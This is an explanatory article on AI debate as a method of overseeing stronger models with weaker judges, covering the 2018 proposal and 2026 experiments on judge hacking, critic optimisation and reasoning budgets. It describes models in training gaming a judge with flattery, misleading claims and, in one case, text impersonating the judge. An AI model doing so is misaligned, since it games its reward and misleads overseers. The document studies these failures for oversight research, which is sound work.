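# AI debate as an oversight method: how reasoning budgets change what debaters argue and what judges believe

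## Debate, its judge and its reasoning budgets

Debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. Two AI models argue over an answer, one for it and one against it, and a judge reads the exchange and decides. The judge may be a person or another AI model, and the case that matters most is the one where it is less capable than the debaters. Researchers study debate chiefly as a way of training models: the judge's verdict becomes the reward, in the hope that a model which learns to win such arguments will also learn to give correct answers. (The phrase "multi-agent debate" usually means something else, a group discussion in which several models pool their answers.)

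Debate is meant to address the problem known as scalable oversight. Developers train language models largely by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Scoring is easy when a program can run tests or compare a number with the known result. It is hard for a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation, two examples from the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, because the person giving feedback may be unable to write such a report or tell whether it is right.

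One solution is to have an AI model do the scoring, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model in training tends to find the judge's systematic errors and produce whatever the judge overrates, such as flattery, boasting or misleading claims, so that its scores go up while its work gets worse. This is called judge hacking, and it sets in faster when the judge is weaker. In the paper's experiment at Google DeepMind, the judge solves about 67% of held-out competition-style mathematics problems when it attempts them itself. The model in training starts slightly below that figure and soon passes it, and from then on a weaker model is grading a stronger one.

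AI companies may come to depend on some solution to this. The interviewer Tom Reed asked Geoffrey Irving for his rough guess at how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind plan to deal with misaligned superintelligence. Irving named character training, "some version of scalable oversight" and a lot of monitoring.

### The training game of 2018

Irving had proposed one version of debate eight years before the 2026 experiments, in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). The paper starts by ranking tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. In the easiest case, a person can demonstrate the task and the machine imitates them. In the next, the person cannot do the task but can recognise a good performance, as with a robot doing a backflip. In harder cases, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find. A second system could point out the flaw, but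 the person may also struggle to assess that objection and need someone to point out what is wrong with it, and so on. Debate continues this process, with the machines objecting to each other until they reach a point that the judge can settle.

In a debate, two agents receive a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements. The judge reads everything and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so each agent tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The agents train by self-play, in which a model improves by playing against itself. After training, a user can take the answer an agent gives at the start without holding the debate.

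Irving and colleagues based their case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If an agent gives a false answer, an equally capable opponent can look for the flaw and show the judge only that. The liar must then defend it with another false statement, which the opponent can also attack. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues called it an empirical question whether the claim holds in any particular setting, and listed ways it could fail. A judge may hold on to a false belief whatever the opponent says, and they acknowledged that training a system to be as convincing as possible "sounds dangerous".

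The holiday example in "AI safety via debate" shows why a debate can be short. Asked where to go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The full case for either destination would be a huge tree of considerations, but the debate follows a single path through it. The drawback is that an agent that switches arguments admits defeat. If Alice had answered Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Bob should win, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

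The one experiment in the 2018 paper tested something close to this rule. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Two agents saw the whole digit and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six randomly chosen pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest agent won 88.9% of games if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if the liar could switch digits during the game. The agents could not lie about a pixel, though, which makes this setting much easier for the judge than free text.

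*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) showed in theory that ideal debaters could lead a limited judge to the right answer on questions far beyond what it could check alone. However, the honest debater might need exponentially many computing steps, a requirement that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) set out to remove in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

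### One debate about a program

The experiments of 2026 mostly use an asymmetric form of debate. One debater, the proposer, gives an answer and defends it, and the other, the critic, argues that the answer is wrong. Often a single model plays both roles under different instructions. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on scalable oversight, published a case that shows what the participants say to each other.

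The question comes from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. A tree has N arms, each M vertices long, joined at a central vertex. A walker starts at the centre and moves at each step to a random neighbour, painting each vertex it reaches. The program must compute the expected number of steps until the walker has painted every vertex.

The proposer sees the problem and an instruction to return one Python program with no text after it. Its program computes N × M × (N × M + N − 1), which is wrong. The comments in the code show how the model arrived at the formula. It wrote that it still had to verify the result against the sample, tried N = 2 and M = 2, got the expected 20 and added "Yes!".

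The critic sees the problem and the program, including its comments. Under Arcadia's instructions, it must pick one to three flaws, give a concrete input on which the program fails if it can, and never concede that the program is correct. In one critique, the critic correctly notes that the formula fits a single data point. It then tries N = 1, M = 1 and N = 1, M = 2, and reports that the formula happens to be right on both. It finds a failure at N = 2, M = 1, where the formula gives 6 and the critic says the answer should be 4.

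The correct value is 5. The walker takes one step to reach the first leaf and one to return to the centre. It then has a one-half chance of reaching the other leaf on each attempt, and each miss adds two steps, so this last stage takes three steps on average. The critic therefore chose an input on which the program does fail, but supported its claim with a wrong number.

In the longer version of the game, the proposer then sees the critique and writes a rebuttal. It is told to trace its own code on the critic's input and, like the critic, not to concede. In this example, the rebuttal could truthfully point out that 4 is wrong, but it would still be defending a program that prints 6.

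The judge sees the problem, the program and any critique and rebuttal. It answers "yes" if it thinks the program will pass all the hidden tests and "no" if not. Neither the judge nor the debaters see those tests, which the experimenters use afterwards to find out who was right.

These instructions depart from the 2018 design, in which "No one is forced to lie", as a heading in that paper puts it. Agents in that design could choose what to argue for, and two honest agents could agree. Arcadia's critic has to attack correct programs as well as incorrect ones. Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts, one telling the critic to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws, and the other telling it to present the strongest evidence against the solution. Under either prompt, though, the critic is rewarded more when the judge rejects the answer.

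### Credence, two accuracies and the unopposed model

Arcadia's judge outputs only "yes" or "no", but a language model assigns a probability to each possible word before it produces one. The judge credence is the probability the judge assigns to the proposer's answer being correct, calculated by dividing the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The credence was 0.0 after the critique just described, and 0.59 after a different critique of the same incorrect program that found no input where the formula breaks.

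Proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is correct, and judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is correct. Earlier experiments used debate to help a judge reach better verdicts, so they reported judge accuracy. If the purpose is training, proposer accuracy matters more, because people will use the proposer's answers. The two can move in opposite directions, as an invented example with 100 problems shows.

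| | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from the proposer | 50 | 70 |
| Correct answers that the judge accepts | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong answers that the judge rejects | 40 | 27 |
| Proposer accuracy | 50% | 70% |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 62% |

In this example the critic has become more persuasive, and the judge now accepts only 50% of correct answers. It accepts just 10% of wrong ones, however, so the proposer still gains by being right. Arcadia Alignment makes the general point that the judge's signal has to be informative on average, which is possible even with a mediocre judge. But if the gap between 50% and 10% closed, the proposer would learn nothing from the reward, and if it reversed, training would push the proposer towards wrong answers.

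Raw judge accuracy can also be misleading when correct answers are rare. A judge that rejects everything is 90% accurate against a proposer that is wrong 90% of the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore track the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is less sensitive to this imbalance because it combines all four outcomes (correct or wrong answers, accepted or rejected). A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement with the truth, and 0 means no relation to it. In the invented example, the coefficient falls from 0.60 to 0.38.

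Testing whether the opponent in a debate contributes anything requires a comparison without one. In consultancy, a single model argues for its answer unopposed. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the judge may also question the model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge rules on the answer either directly or after the model has defended it. Debate's gain over a bare answer may therefore differ from its gain over a defended one, and only the second comparison isolates what an independent critic adds to advocacy.

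### What a bigger budget buys

Researchers can give the participants in a debate more resources in several ways, and a result about one way may not hold for another.

Hidden reasoning is text that a model writes before its visible argument and that neither the judge nor the opponent sees. It uses tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. Kenton and colleagues let both debaters reason in this way, while Arcadia Alignment switched it off for its main debater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to save money. According to Kenton and colleagues, a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues limited the debaters' chain of thought to 768 tokens. Without hidden reasoning, a model still works things out as it writes, but it does so in the visible text, where it can help the opponent. For example, the proposer reasoned in its code comments, and the critic's remark about the single data point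 repeats what those comments revealed.

Irving and colleagues suggested that each agent could have access to the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes while producing its output. Intentional lies would then be trivial for the opponent to discover, though not necessarily to refute. When reasoning is hidden, by contrast, the opponent sees only the finished argument.

Kenton and colleagues capped visible critiques and rebuttals at 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. The cap did not apply to hidden reasoning. A critic could therefore reason at length in private but had to fit the result into a short paragraph, whereas Arcadia's critic could write up to three paragraphs with no hidden reasoning. A single token limit on the whole output would hide this difference.

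If a debate ends after the critique, the critic has the last word, and adding a rebuttal gives it to the proposer. Each extra turn also adds tokens, so a protocol with more turns may do better only because the models did more computing. Arcadia checked for this by giving a lone proposer a thinking budget as large as the longest critique and rebuttal combined.

Optimisation pressure is how strongly a debater's arguments are selected or trained to win over the judge. In training, it grows with the number of steps. Arcadia approximated it with best-of-N, which takes less compute: draw N outputs and keep the one that the judge scores highest for the side that wrote it. For each question, Arcadia drew 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals of each critique, about 52,500 calls to the debater model in all. Drawing more samples doesn't make any one of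 them better reasoned, but selection can pick out a critique that happened to find the right flaw. Best-of-N may therefore provide some of the benefit of hidden reasoning by using many samples instead of more reasoning tokens.

The judge's reasoning budget can vary too. Arcadia's judge normally answered in a single token without reasoning first. In one variation on the coding problems, Arcadia let the judge reason and estimated its credence from the share of "yes" verdicts in eight samples. Kenton and colleagues also sampled their judge eight times and averaged the votes, so six votes out of eight for the proposer gave it a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Reasoning can change the verdict, whereas repeated sampling only smooths the score. Eight votes also allow only nine possible scores, so many answers will tie. Arcadia therefore preferred the single-token probability, although it acknowledges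 that a judge in real training would probably reason.

### The conjecture about false objections

One interaction between these budgets affects whether a judge can recognise a valid criticism. A critic with no private space to reason must try out its objections in front of the judge, so it raises false ones before it reaches a true one. After reading the false objections, the judge doubts the true one.

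Among the limitations of its own experiments, Arcadia Alignment noted that with reasoning off, its critic often went through a few supposed flaws that it "ultimately realises are not flaws" before settling on an actual one, and that by then "the judge will be very suspicious". The group observed this while running the debates, but did not report how often such critiques occur or compare the judge's credence after a true objection alone with its credence after the same objection preceded by false ones. The program with the wrong formula is at best a loose test of this effect. Its critic reported two checks that found no flaw before one that did, and the judge's credence still dropped to 0.0, but the critic had not claimed that the program failed the first two.

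A spurious objection is a claimed flaw that isn't real, and a false start is a spurious objection that the critic withdraws later in the same text. A critic that never withdraws anything may be guessing, or may have learned that the judge rewards confident accusations, both of which are different from thinking aloud.

The judge's suspicion would be justified under the 2018 rules. Irving and colleagues argued that a debater need only expose a flaw in one of an opponent's arguments to win, however many the opponent has made, so a proposer with a wrong answer could win by refuting the critic's weakest objection. But they were describing agents at the end of training, which already use their best arguments. A critic that finds its best argument partway through writing is a different case. The judges in the 2026 experiments also have different instructions. Arcadia's judge, like that of Kenton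 and colleagues, must decide whether the answer is correct, whatever mistakes the critic made.

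## Measuring how debaters' strategies change under optimisation

Arcadia Alignment came across its critic's false objections while studying how a debate changes as each side gets better at winning. Reinforcement learning would test this directly, but a training run is expensive, and its outcome depends on many technical settings besides the rules of the debate. Arcadia Alignment therefore left the debater model unchanged and varied only the weight given to each of its outputs.

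### Selection as a stand-in for training

For each question, Arcadia drew 50 solutions, 50 critiques per solution and 20 rebuttals per critique. These form a tree with the question at its root. The judge read every path through the tree, and Arcadia recorded the judge's credence at the end of each.

After that, no model needs to run again. Training would make a proposer more likely to write the solutions that the judge favours, and a critic more likely to write the most damaging critiques. Arcadia imitates both changes by shifting weight between the branches of the tree, and it can calculate the effect of weak or strong selection from the same transcripts.

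The rule for shifting weight is best-of-n, with n draws from the pool of N outputs and each output returned to the pool after its draw. Suppose the outputs have ranks from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest). The kept output has rank r or lower whenever all n draws do, which happens with probability (r/N)^n. Subtracting the probability that all n draws rank below r leaves the probability that the kept output has exactly rank r:

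P(r) = (r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

With a pool of five outputs and two draws, the probabilities of selecting each output, from worst to best, are 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36. With a single draw, each output has a probability of 0.20, so there is no selection for quality. With ten draws, the best output has a probability of 0.89.

The critic uses the same formula with the ranking reversed, because its best critique is the one that leaves the judge with the lowest credence in the solution.

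Arcadia works backwards from the last move in the debate. For each of the 50 solutions, it weights the critiques by the critic's formula and averages the judge's credences with those weights, which gives the solution's value under attack. It then ranks the solutions by value and applies the formula again to get the proposer's weights. Proposer accuracy is the total weight on correct solutions. When there is a rebuttal, Arcadia first averages over the 20 rebuttals of each critique, with more weight on those that raise the judge's credence, and then weights the critiques towards those with lower averages.

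The proposer and the critic each have their own number of draws, so Arcadia can make one more selective without changing the other. A best-of-1 critic, which Arcadia calls unoptimised, weights all 50 critiques equally.

Debate researchers had used best-of-N before, though for a different purpose. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo debaters with best-of-16 sampling. According to Arcadia, that work used a placeholder for one player's turn when scoring the other's arguments, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues had a language model pick the most persuasive argument in their 2024 experiments. Both studies used multiple-choice questions and measured judge accuracy. Arcadia has the proposer write its own answer, lets each critique respond to a particular solution, and measures how often the selected solution is correct.

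### A tree worked by hand

An invented example with three solutions and two critiques of each illustrates the calculation. Only solution A is correct, and the numbers are judge credences.

| Solution | Judge alone | After the milder critique | After the harsher critique | Unoptimised critic | Best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
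| C (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The unoptimised critic's column is the plain average of the two critiques. With two draws from a pool of two, the harsher critique gets three quarters of the weight, so A's value is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.50.

Two draws from a pool of three give the proposer's solutions weights of 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, from lowest-ranked to highest. Against the judge alone, B ranks first and A second, so proposer accuracy is 3/9, or 33%, no better than choosing at random. With ten draws it falls to about 2%, because nearly all the weight has moved to B. The average credence in the selected solution rises from 0.63 with one draw to 0.80 with ten. This pattern, which requires no training, fits a definition in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), in which the true quality of the selected outputs falls past some strength of selection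 although their score continues to rise.

Adding the unoptimised critic puts A first. Proposer accuracy is now 56% with two draws and 98% with ten.

The harsher best-of-2 critic lowers the value of all three solutions but doesn't change their order, so the proposer's weights, which depend only on that order, stay the same. For the same reason, a critic that made the judge more suspicious of every solution by the same amount would not change proposer accuracy, however much it reduced judge accuracy.

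A harsher critic matters only if it changes which solution ranks higher, and that change can help either the correct or the wrong solution. Suppose solution B has a flaw that only one of its two critiques finds, so the judge's credence in B is 0.90 after one critique and 0.00 after the other, while its credences in A are 0.50 and 0.30. B has the higher average, 0.45 to 0.40, but a best-of-2 critic finds the flaw more often and puts A ahead, 0.35 to 0.23. If the numbers are swapped, so that the correct solution faces one devastating but spurious objection, the correct solution has the higher average and the harsher critic puts the wrong one ahead. Optimising the critic therefore helps if the critiques that most reduce the judge's credence tend to be about real flaws.

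### Questions, models and cost

Arcadia used 28 questions from three sources. Ten were programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The rest came from ARC-AGI-1, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, and miniF2F-Lean, in which the solver proves a theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. A program can mark the answers in all three, so Arcadia could measure proposer accuracy exactly. It started with such tasks because it thinks that if debate training doesn't help on them, it will almost certainly not help on tasks that are harder to check.

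The debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning off, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker model with open weights. Arcadia needed open weights to read the judge's token probabilities directly.

Selection can raise accuracy only if the pool holds both correct and wrong solutions. Arcadia therefore kept questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved in one to four of eight attempts (more than 5% and at most 60%). This makes any effect easier to see, but it means the results describe problems at the edge of the model's ability. Arcadia later repeated the comparison on 30 questions drawn at random from those that Sonnet solved at least once, but not every time, in 50 attempts. The general trends were the same, though the rebuttal helped more on ARC-AGI than before.

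The debater's calls cost about $500 per question even at Anthropic's batch prices, while the judge added about $3. Around 95% of the debater's calls are rebuttals, with 50,000 rebuttals for every 2,500 critiques. Arcadia's debates stop after the rebuttals because sampling 20 replies to each one would take another million calls, raising the cost to roughly $10,000 per question at the same price per call.

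### What each extra round changed

With no critic, Arcadia increased selection on the proposer from best-of-1 to best-of-20 and measured how highly the judge rated the selected solutions and how many were correct. On LiveCodeBench, ratings rose and accuracy fell. On ARC-AGI, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points, so optimising against a weak judge does not always reduce accuracy. The prompts may explain the difference, though Arcadia did not test this. The ARC-AGI judge receives the proposer's reasoning along with its grids and can compare the stated rule with the examples, whereas the other two judges receive only the finished program or proof.

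Adding an unoptimised critic reduced judge hacking on LiveCodeBench and Lean. The judge rated the selected solutions lower, and more of them were correct. On LiveCodeBench, the critic eliminated the decline in accuracy.

The rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI. On Lean, giving the proposer the last word lowered accuracy, and the proposer convinced the judge more often. Arcadia describes the Lean pattern as qualitatively different but does not explain it. One reason may be that the rebuttal prompt for programs asks for a step-by-step trace of the code on the critic's input, which a judge can follow. A dispute over a Lean proof often depends on whether a library contains a certain lemma, and a judge that must answer in one token cannot look it up.

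The single proposer with the larger thinking budget did not match debate's gains on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI, but it did better than debate on Lean.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that rebuttals neither improved nor worsened the judge's verdicts. This is compatible with Arcadia's result, because the experiment measured how well the judge classified given answers, whereas Arcadia measured which answers selection favours. A rebuttal could leave the judge's error rate unchanged and still affect which wrong answers selection favours.

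Arcadia found similar steps with other debaters (GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2) and other judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 12B), so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one pair of models. However, all the tests used the same few questions.

### Optimising the critic made no measurable difference

Debate training is supposed to work by making both sides stronger, so that as the proposer learns to hide flaws, the critic learns to find them. Arcadia tested the critic's part by comparing the unoptimised critic with a best-of-10 critic. Proposer accuracy was almost the same with either critic in all three domains. Optimising the rebuttal made no clear difference either.

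The results on LiveCodeBench were less clear than the average. Without a rebuttal, a stronger critic had either no consistent effect or a negative one. With a rebuttal, it appeared to help a little once selection on the proposer was strong. To check whether this was chance, Arcadia resampled the questions, then the solutions to each question, then the critiques of each solution, and recalculated the difference each time. The resulting 95% intervals were too wide to tell.

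Results also differed between questions. A critic usually persuades the judge most easily with a numerical counterexample, and on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions the stronger critic improved accuracy because it computed these counterexamples more reliably. On another question, even the best-of-10 critic could not find a counterexample, and selecting the harshest critiques lowered accuracy. These two outcomes correspond to the two reorderings in the invented tree.

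The null result is only weak evidence that critic optimisation is useless, for reasons Arcadia sets out. If the proposer is barely selective, no critic can help much. When 30% of solutions are correct, a best-of-2 proposer with a perfect judge reaches only 51%, because both draws are wrong 49% of the time. If the critic is barely selective, it seldom changes the order of the solutions. If both are very selective, most of the weight falls on a few transcripts and the estimate becomes noisy. A best-of-10 proposer puts 18% of its weight on one of the 50 solutions, and its accuracy is about as uncertain as a plain average over nine or ten solutions. At best-of-20, it is about as uncertain as an average over five.

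The number of questions matters even more. If the effect of a stronger critic on accuracy varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, a 95% interval for the average effect over ten questions would extend about 14 points either way. An average gain of five points would be well worth having in training, but a test that small could easily miss it. Arcadia concludes that its results do not show whether critic optimisation is useful, unnecessary or harmful. It also did not vary the debaters' prompts, which may matter a lot when the critic's instructions forbid it to concede.

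### Averaging critiques and selecting the harshest

In a follow-up comment on its post, Arcadia pointed out that the main comparison did not separate two effects of extra critiques. They can give a more reliable estimate of how well a solution stands up to a typical critique, and they can help the critic find its most damaging attack.

Despite its name, the "unoptimised" critic gets the full benefit of averaging, because a solution's value under it is the average credence over all 50 critiques. This removes a lot of noise. Suppose that a correct solution would have an average credence of 0.5 over endless critiques and a wrong one 0.4, and that the credences after single critiques are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.3. The correct solution would then come out ahead 59% of the time after one critique each and 95% of the time after 50 each, even though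 the critic is no better.

Arcadia separated the two effects by using the same number of critiques in two ways, either averaging over them or keeping only the strongest. Averaging produced a large gain, while selecting the strongest critique added very little, except on LiveCodeBench when the debate included a rebuttal. Arcadia found the gain from averaging surprising because recent work had suggested that a simple majority vote does as well as more complex methods of pooling a model's answers, but pooling through critiques did about 20 points better.

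This finding changes how we should interpret the gains from debate in Arcadia's experiment. Irving and colleagues' 2018 argument depends on an opponent finding the decisive flaw and showing it to the judge. Averaging over 50 critiques can work without such an opponent if critiques of wrong solutions are, on the whole, somewhat more convincing than critiques of correct ones. That is a much weaker requirement, but it's not clear that it would hold when the critics are trying hard to mislead.

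*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports a similar result with images. With a fixed judge, accuracy fell under consultancy as the agent became more capable, but held steady under debate. However, debate barely outperformed an ensemble of the judge's own verdicts over random masks of the image. The researchers concluded that the opponent mostly acted as a regulariser, a check that stops the agent from drifting into the judge's errors.

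Averaging over many critiques is also harder in training, because matching Arcadia's pool size would take 50 critic outputs for each proposer output. With one critique per solution, the proposer's reward would contain all the noise that Arcadia removes by averaging over its unoptimised critic's outputs, and training would need more steps to overcome it.

### From best-of-N to reinforcement learning

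One objection to Arcadia's method is that selecting the best of ten outputs resembles a single step of training, and real training takes many. Arcadia replies that selection acts on the outputs directly, whereas one training step changes the model's weights slightly and its behaviour even less. It considers best-of-10 strong enough to be informative because the rate at which the proposer persuades the judge changes by more than 20 percentage points, and judge hacking already appears in some settings. Even so, Arcadia regards success under best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to work in training.

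The comparison between best-of-n and reinforcement learning goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the small models with each method and tracked the score the large model gave. With both methods, that score rose at first and later fell.

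The two methods move a model very different distances from where it began. Gao and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence, which grows as the model's distribution of outputs departs from the original one. For best-of-n it is approximately

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

where the logarithm is the natural one. Best-of-10 gives 1.4 and best-of-20 gives 2.0. Reaching 10 took Gao and colleagues 60,000 samples per prompt. Under reinforcement learning, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step starts from the model that the last one produced. Best-of-n searches close to the original model.

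However, equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation, since much of the divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that do not affect the score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the small model's score, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked at a higher true score. Arcadia relies on this similarity. It expects that if accuracy rises or falls as the proposer wins more often, it will move the same way in training, though the accuracy reached at best-of-10 may not carry over. It calls the correspondence "subtle" with two players. Gao and colleagues optimised against a fixed target, whereas a proposer in debate training faces a critic that also changes.

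A second scaling law suggests why more selection would not be enough by itself. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the gain depends on the amount of data behind the reward model. Their answer is that it grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from and K is the KL divergence. In their theory, optimisation is like picking the best of many random draws with only noisy information about which is better. Once K exceeds log M, that information has run out, and pushing further risks fitting the reward model's errors. They tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation, for best-of-n among other methods.

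The formula doesn't transfer directly to debate because a language model acting as judge has no M, but the underlying idea may. A judge that sees only the program has a limited ability to tell whether it is correct, and a proposer that selects too hard for that ability will pick wrong programs that the judge mistakes for correct ones. A critique by a stronger model gives the judge more information. This would explain the LiveCodeBench result, where the same amount of selection lowered accuracy without a critic but not with one.

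Best-of-N also misses some effects of training. It selects separately for each question, so it cannot show a trick learned on one question spreading to others. Arcadia worries about "universal judge-hacking", an approach that persuades the judge whatever the question. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic, it came to insert commentary impersonating the judge in almost every answer. A habit like this might be too rare in the original model to appear among 50 samples, but reinforcement learning can make it common by rewarding each early instance.

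The same limitation affects the critic result. An unoptimised critic may be enough against a proposer that has had no chance to learn its weaknesses. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues kept critics frozen while the proposer trained, and did no better than with the judge alone. They concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential, which is the opposite of what Arcadia's averages suggest. The setups differ in many ways, but Arcadia had raised the possibility that optimising the critic helps only once the proposer has begun to exploit a fixed one, and best-of-10 selection may not reach that point.

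## Critics with no private space to reason

All 2,500 critiques that Arcadia Alignment collected for each question came from a model with its reasoning switched off. Averaging the critiques or selecting among them can therefore use only what the model worked out while writing, and the transcripts Arcadia published show that this limit matters.

### Looking for a flaw in front of the judge

A language model writes one token at a time and can't delete what it has written. It does limited computation per token, so it usually has to write out a long calculation step by step to get it right. Without hidden reasoning, the model has to put those steps in the visible reply or guess the result.

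Arcadia's critic reports inputs in the order it tries them, whereas a human reviewer would try several and report only the one on which the program fails. In the published transcripts, the critic also claims that the program fails before it has found a failing input, perhaps because its instructions tell it to describe what goes wrong first and then give a failing input "if you can".

Arcadia Alignment blames the false starts on the critic's lack of private space to reason, because the critic has to begin its attack without "the compute to figure out where the flaw actually lies". The false starts are visible in the transcripts, but Arcadia has observed the judge's loss of trust without measuring it.

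The critic's instructions probably add to the problem, although Arcadia did not try other prompts. Because the critic must name "one to three flaws" and may not concede, it has to raise at least one spurious objection whenever the program is correct. If the program has a single flaw, the critic may still add one or two spurious ones to reach the limit of three. The critic must also trace the program on small inputs, and it can write the trace only in the critique.

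The ban on hedging matters too. A reviewer thinking aloud would say that a line looks suspicious and then check it. Arcadia's critic may not say that something "might be fine", so it has to state a suspicion as a fact. If the line turns out to be fine, the critic has to take back an accusation, which looks worse than dropping a doubt.

Arcadia tells only the programming critics how many flaws to find, though the critics for ARC-AGI and Lean aren't allowed to concede either. If the number matters, false starts should be more common in the programming debates. This could be checked in Arcadia's transcripts, which are available on request. The proposers on ARC-AGI and Lean also have an advantage over their critics, because Arcadia tells the proposers to reason step by step before they give the final answer.

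### Two critiques of one wrong formula

The program from the tree problem is a good test because the correct answer can be worked out for every input. For N arms of M vertices each, the program prints N × M × (N × M + N − 1).

From the centre, the walker needs M² steps on average to reach the end of some arm, and all N arms are equally likely. Getting back to the centre takes another M² steps on average. The walker has painted the whole tree once it has visited all N ends. Since each trip leads to a random arm, this is the coupon collector's problem, and the walker needs N × H(N) trips on average, where H(N) = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N. Each trip costs 2M² steps there and back, but the walker doesn't have to return from the last one, so the expected total is

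2M² × N × H(N) − M²

For N = 2 and M = 1 this gives 2 × 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 5, while the program prints 6. For the sample input, N = 2 and M = 2, it gives 24 − 4 = 20, which matches the program.

The critique that Arcadia calls weak left the judge's credence at 0.59, and the one it calls strong lowered the credence to 0.0. The table compares the values each critic claimed with the correct values.

| N | M | Program prints | Correct value | Weak critique | Strong critique |
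|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | not tried |
| 3 | 2 | 48 | 40 | "almost certainly differs" from 48 | not tried |

Small inputs are a poor way to catch this mistake. With one arm, the program correctly prints M² for any length. With two arms, the correct value is 5M² but the program prints 4M² + 2M, and these agree only when M = 2, the value in the sample. Both critics started with the one-arm cases, which a critic that had worked this out in private would never mention.

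The weak critique has a heading that calls the formula "empirically wrong for simple cases". The critic then tries N = 1, M = 1 and finds the formula "accidentally correct". On the next case it starts a calculation, breaks off because this "needs careful computation", and reports another match. The formula does fail on the third case, N = 2, M = 1. The critic correctly breaks the walk down into one step to the first leaf, one step back, an expected two steps lost on failed attempts and one final step. These add up to 5, but the critic adds the last two numbers to get 4 instead of 3. This gives it a total of 6, so it reports a third accidental match instead of a counterexample.

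The critic then changes its argument and correctly says that the true answer must involve sums like the harmonic numbers. It also names an input on which the program fails, N = 3 and M = 2, but does not calculate the correct value.

The strong critique covers the same first three cases. For N = 2, M = 1, the critic adds 1 + 2 + 1 and gets 4. Two of these terms are wrong: returning to the centre takes one step, not two, and reaching the other leaf takes three steps on average, not one. Because 4 differs from the formula's 6, the critic declares that this counterexample "definitively breaks the formula", and the judge agrees completely.

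The two critics therefore attacked the program on the same input, and the one that came closer to the correct calculation lost. A critic that miscalculates the expected answer will usually get a number that differs from the program's output, whether the program is right or wrong. It drops its objection only if its wrong answer happens to match the output, as the weak critique's 6 did. If the program had printed the correct value, 5, the strong critique would have presented its 4 as a counterexample just as confidently. So a critic that can't check its arithmetic in private will tend to produce spurious counterexamples, and selecting critiques by judge credence will keep them if the judge doesn't check the arithmetic either.

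In this case the judge did not catch the error. It had to answer with a single word, so it couldn't write out the calculation. It may still have had its own reasons to doubt the formula, in which case it needed the 4 only as confirmation.

The strong critique won the debate despite its visible failures. The weak critique is closer to what Arcadia described. The critic announces a failure, reports three matches and then makes a true claim, which the judge doubts, but the judge may have doubted it only because it came without a counterexample. Arcadia did not report the judge's credence in this program before any critique, so it is unclear whether 0.59 was a decrease or an increase.

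### A real flaw without a working example

Arcadia's other transcript is from a question on which selecting harsher critiques lowered proposer accuracy. The program has to find the largest output W that a production line can reach within a budget. Each stage can use any mix of two types of machine, one handling A units at a price of P and the other B units at a price of Q.

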